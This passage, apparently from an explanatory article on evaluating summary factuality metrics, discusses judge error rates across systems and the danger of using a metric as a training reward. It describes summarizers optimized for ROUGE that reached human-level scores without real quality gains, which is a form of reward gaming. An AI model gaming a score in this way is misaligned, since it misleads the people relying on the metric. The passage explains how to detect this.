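**Comparing unlike systems** requires hand labels for each system. The checkers inside GauntletScore rejected consistent summaries 13 to 21 points more often on XSum than on CNN/DM, so the seven-point difference in false alarms in the invented case is not extreme. Without labels, a higher score for the system that copies more could reflect either accuracy or style. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ.

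A metric is riskiest when used as a training reward, because training pushes the summarizer towards whatever raises the score. Chaganty and colleagues describe how developers tuned summarizers for ROUGE until the output scored as well as human-written summaries, though human ratings had hardly improved. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) notes, citing earlier studies, that even using a metric to choose the best of several finished summaries can favour that metric.

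Requiring several metrics to agree removes some bad training signals, but not those caused by mistakes the metrics share. Developers should therefore judge the trained summarizer by having people check its new summaries. Labels for the earlier version's summaries are not enough, because training may have changed the summarizer's style and, with it, how often the metrics flag accurate summaries as wrong.
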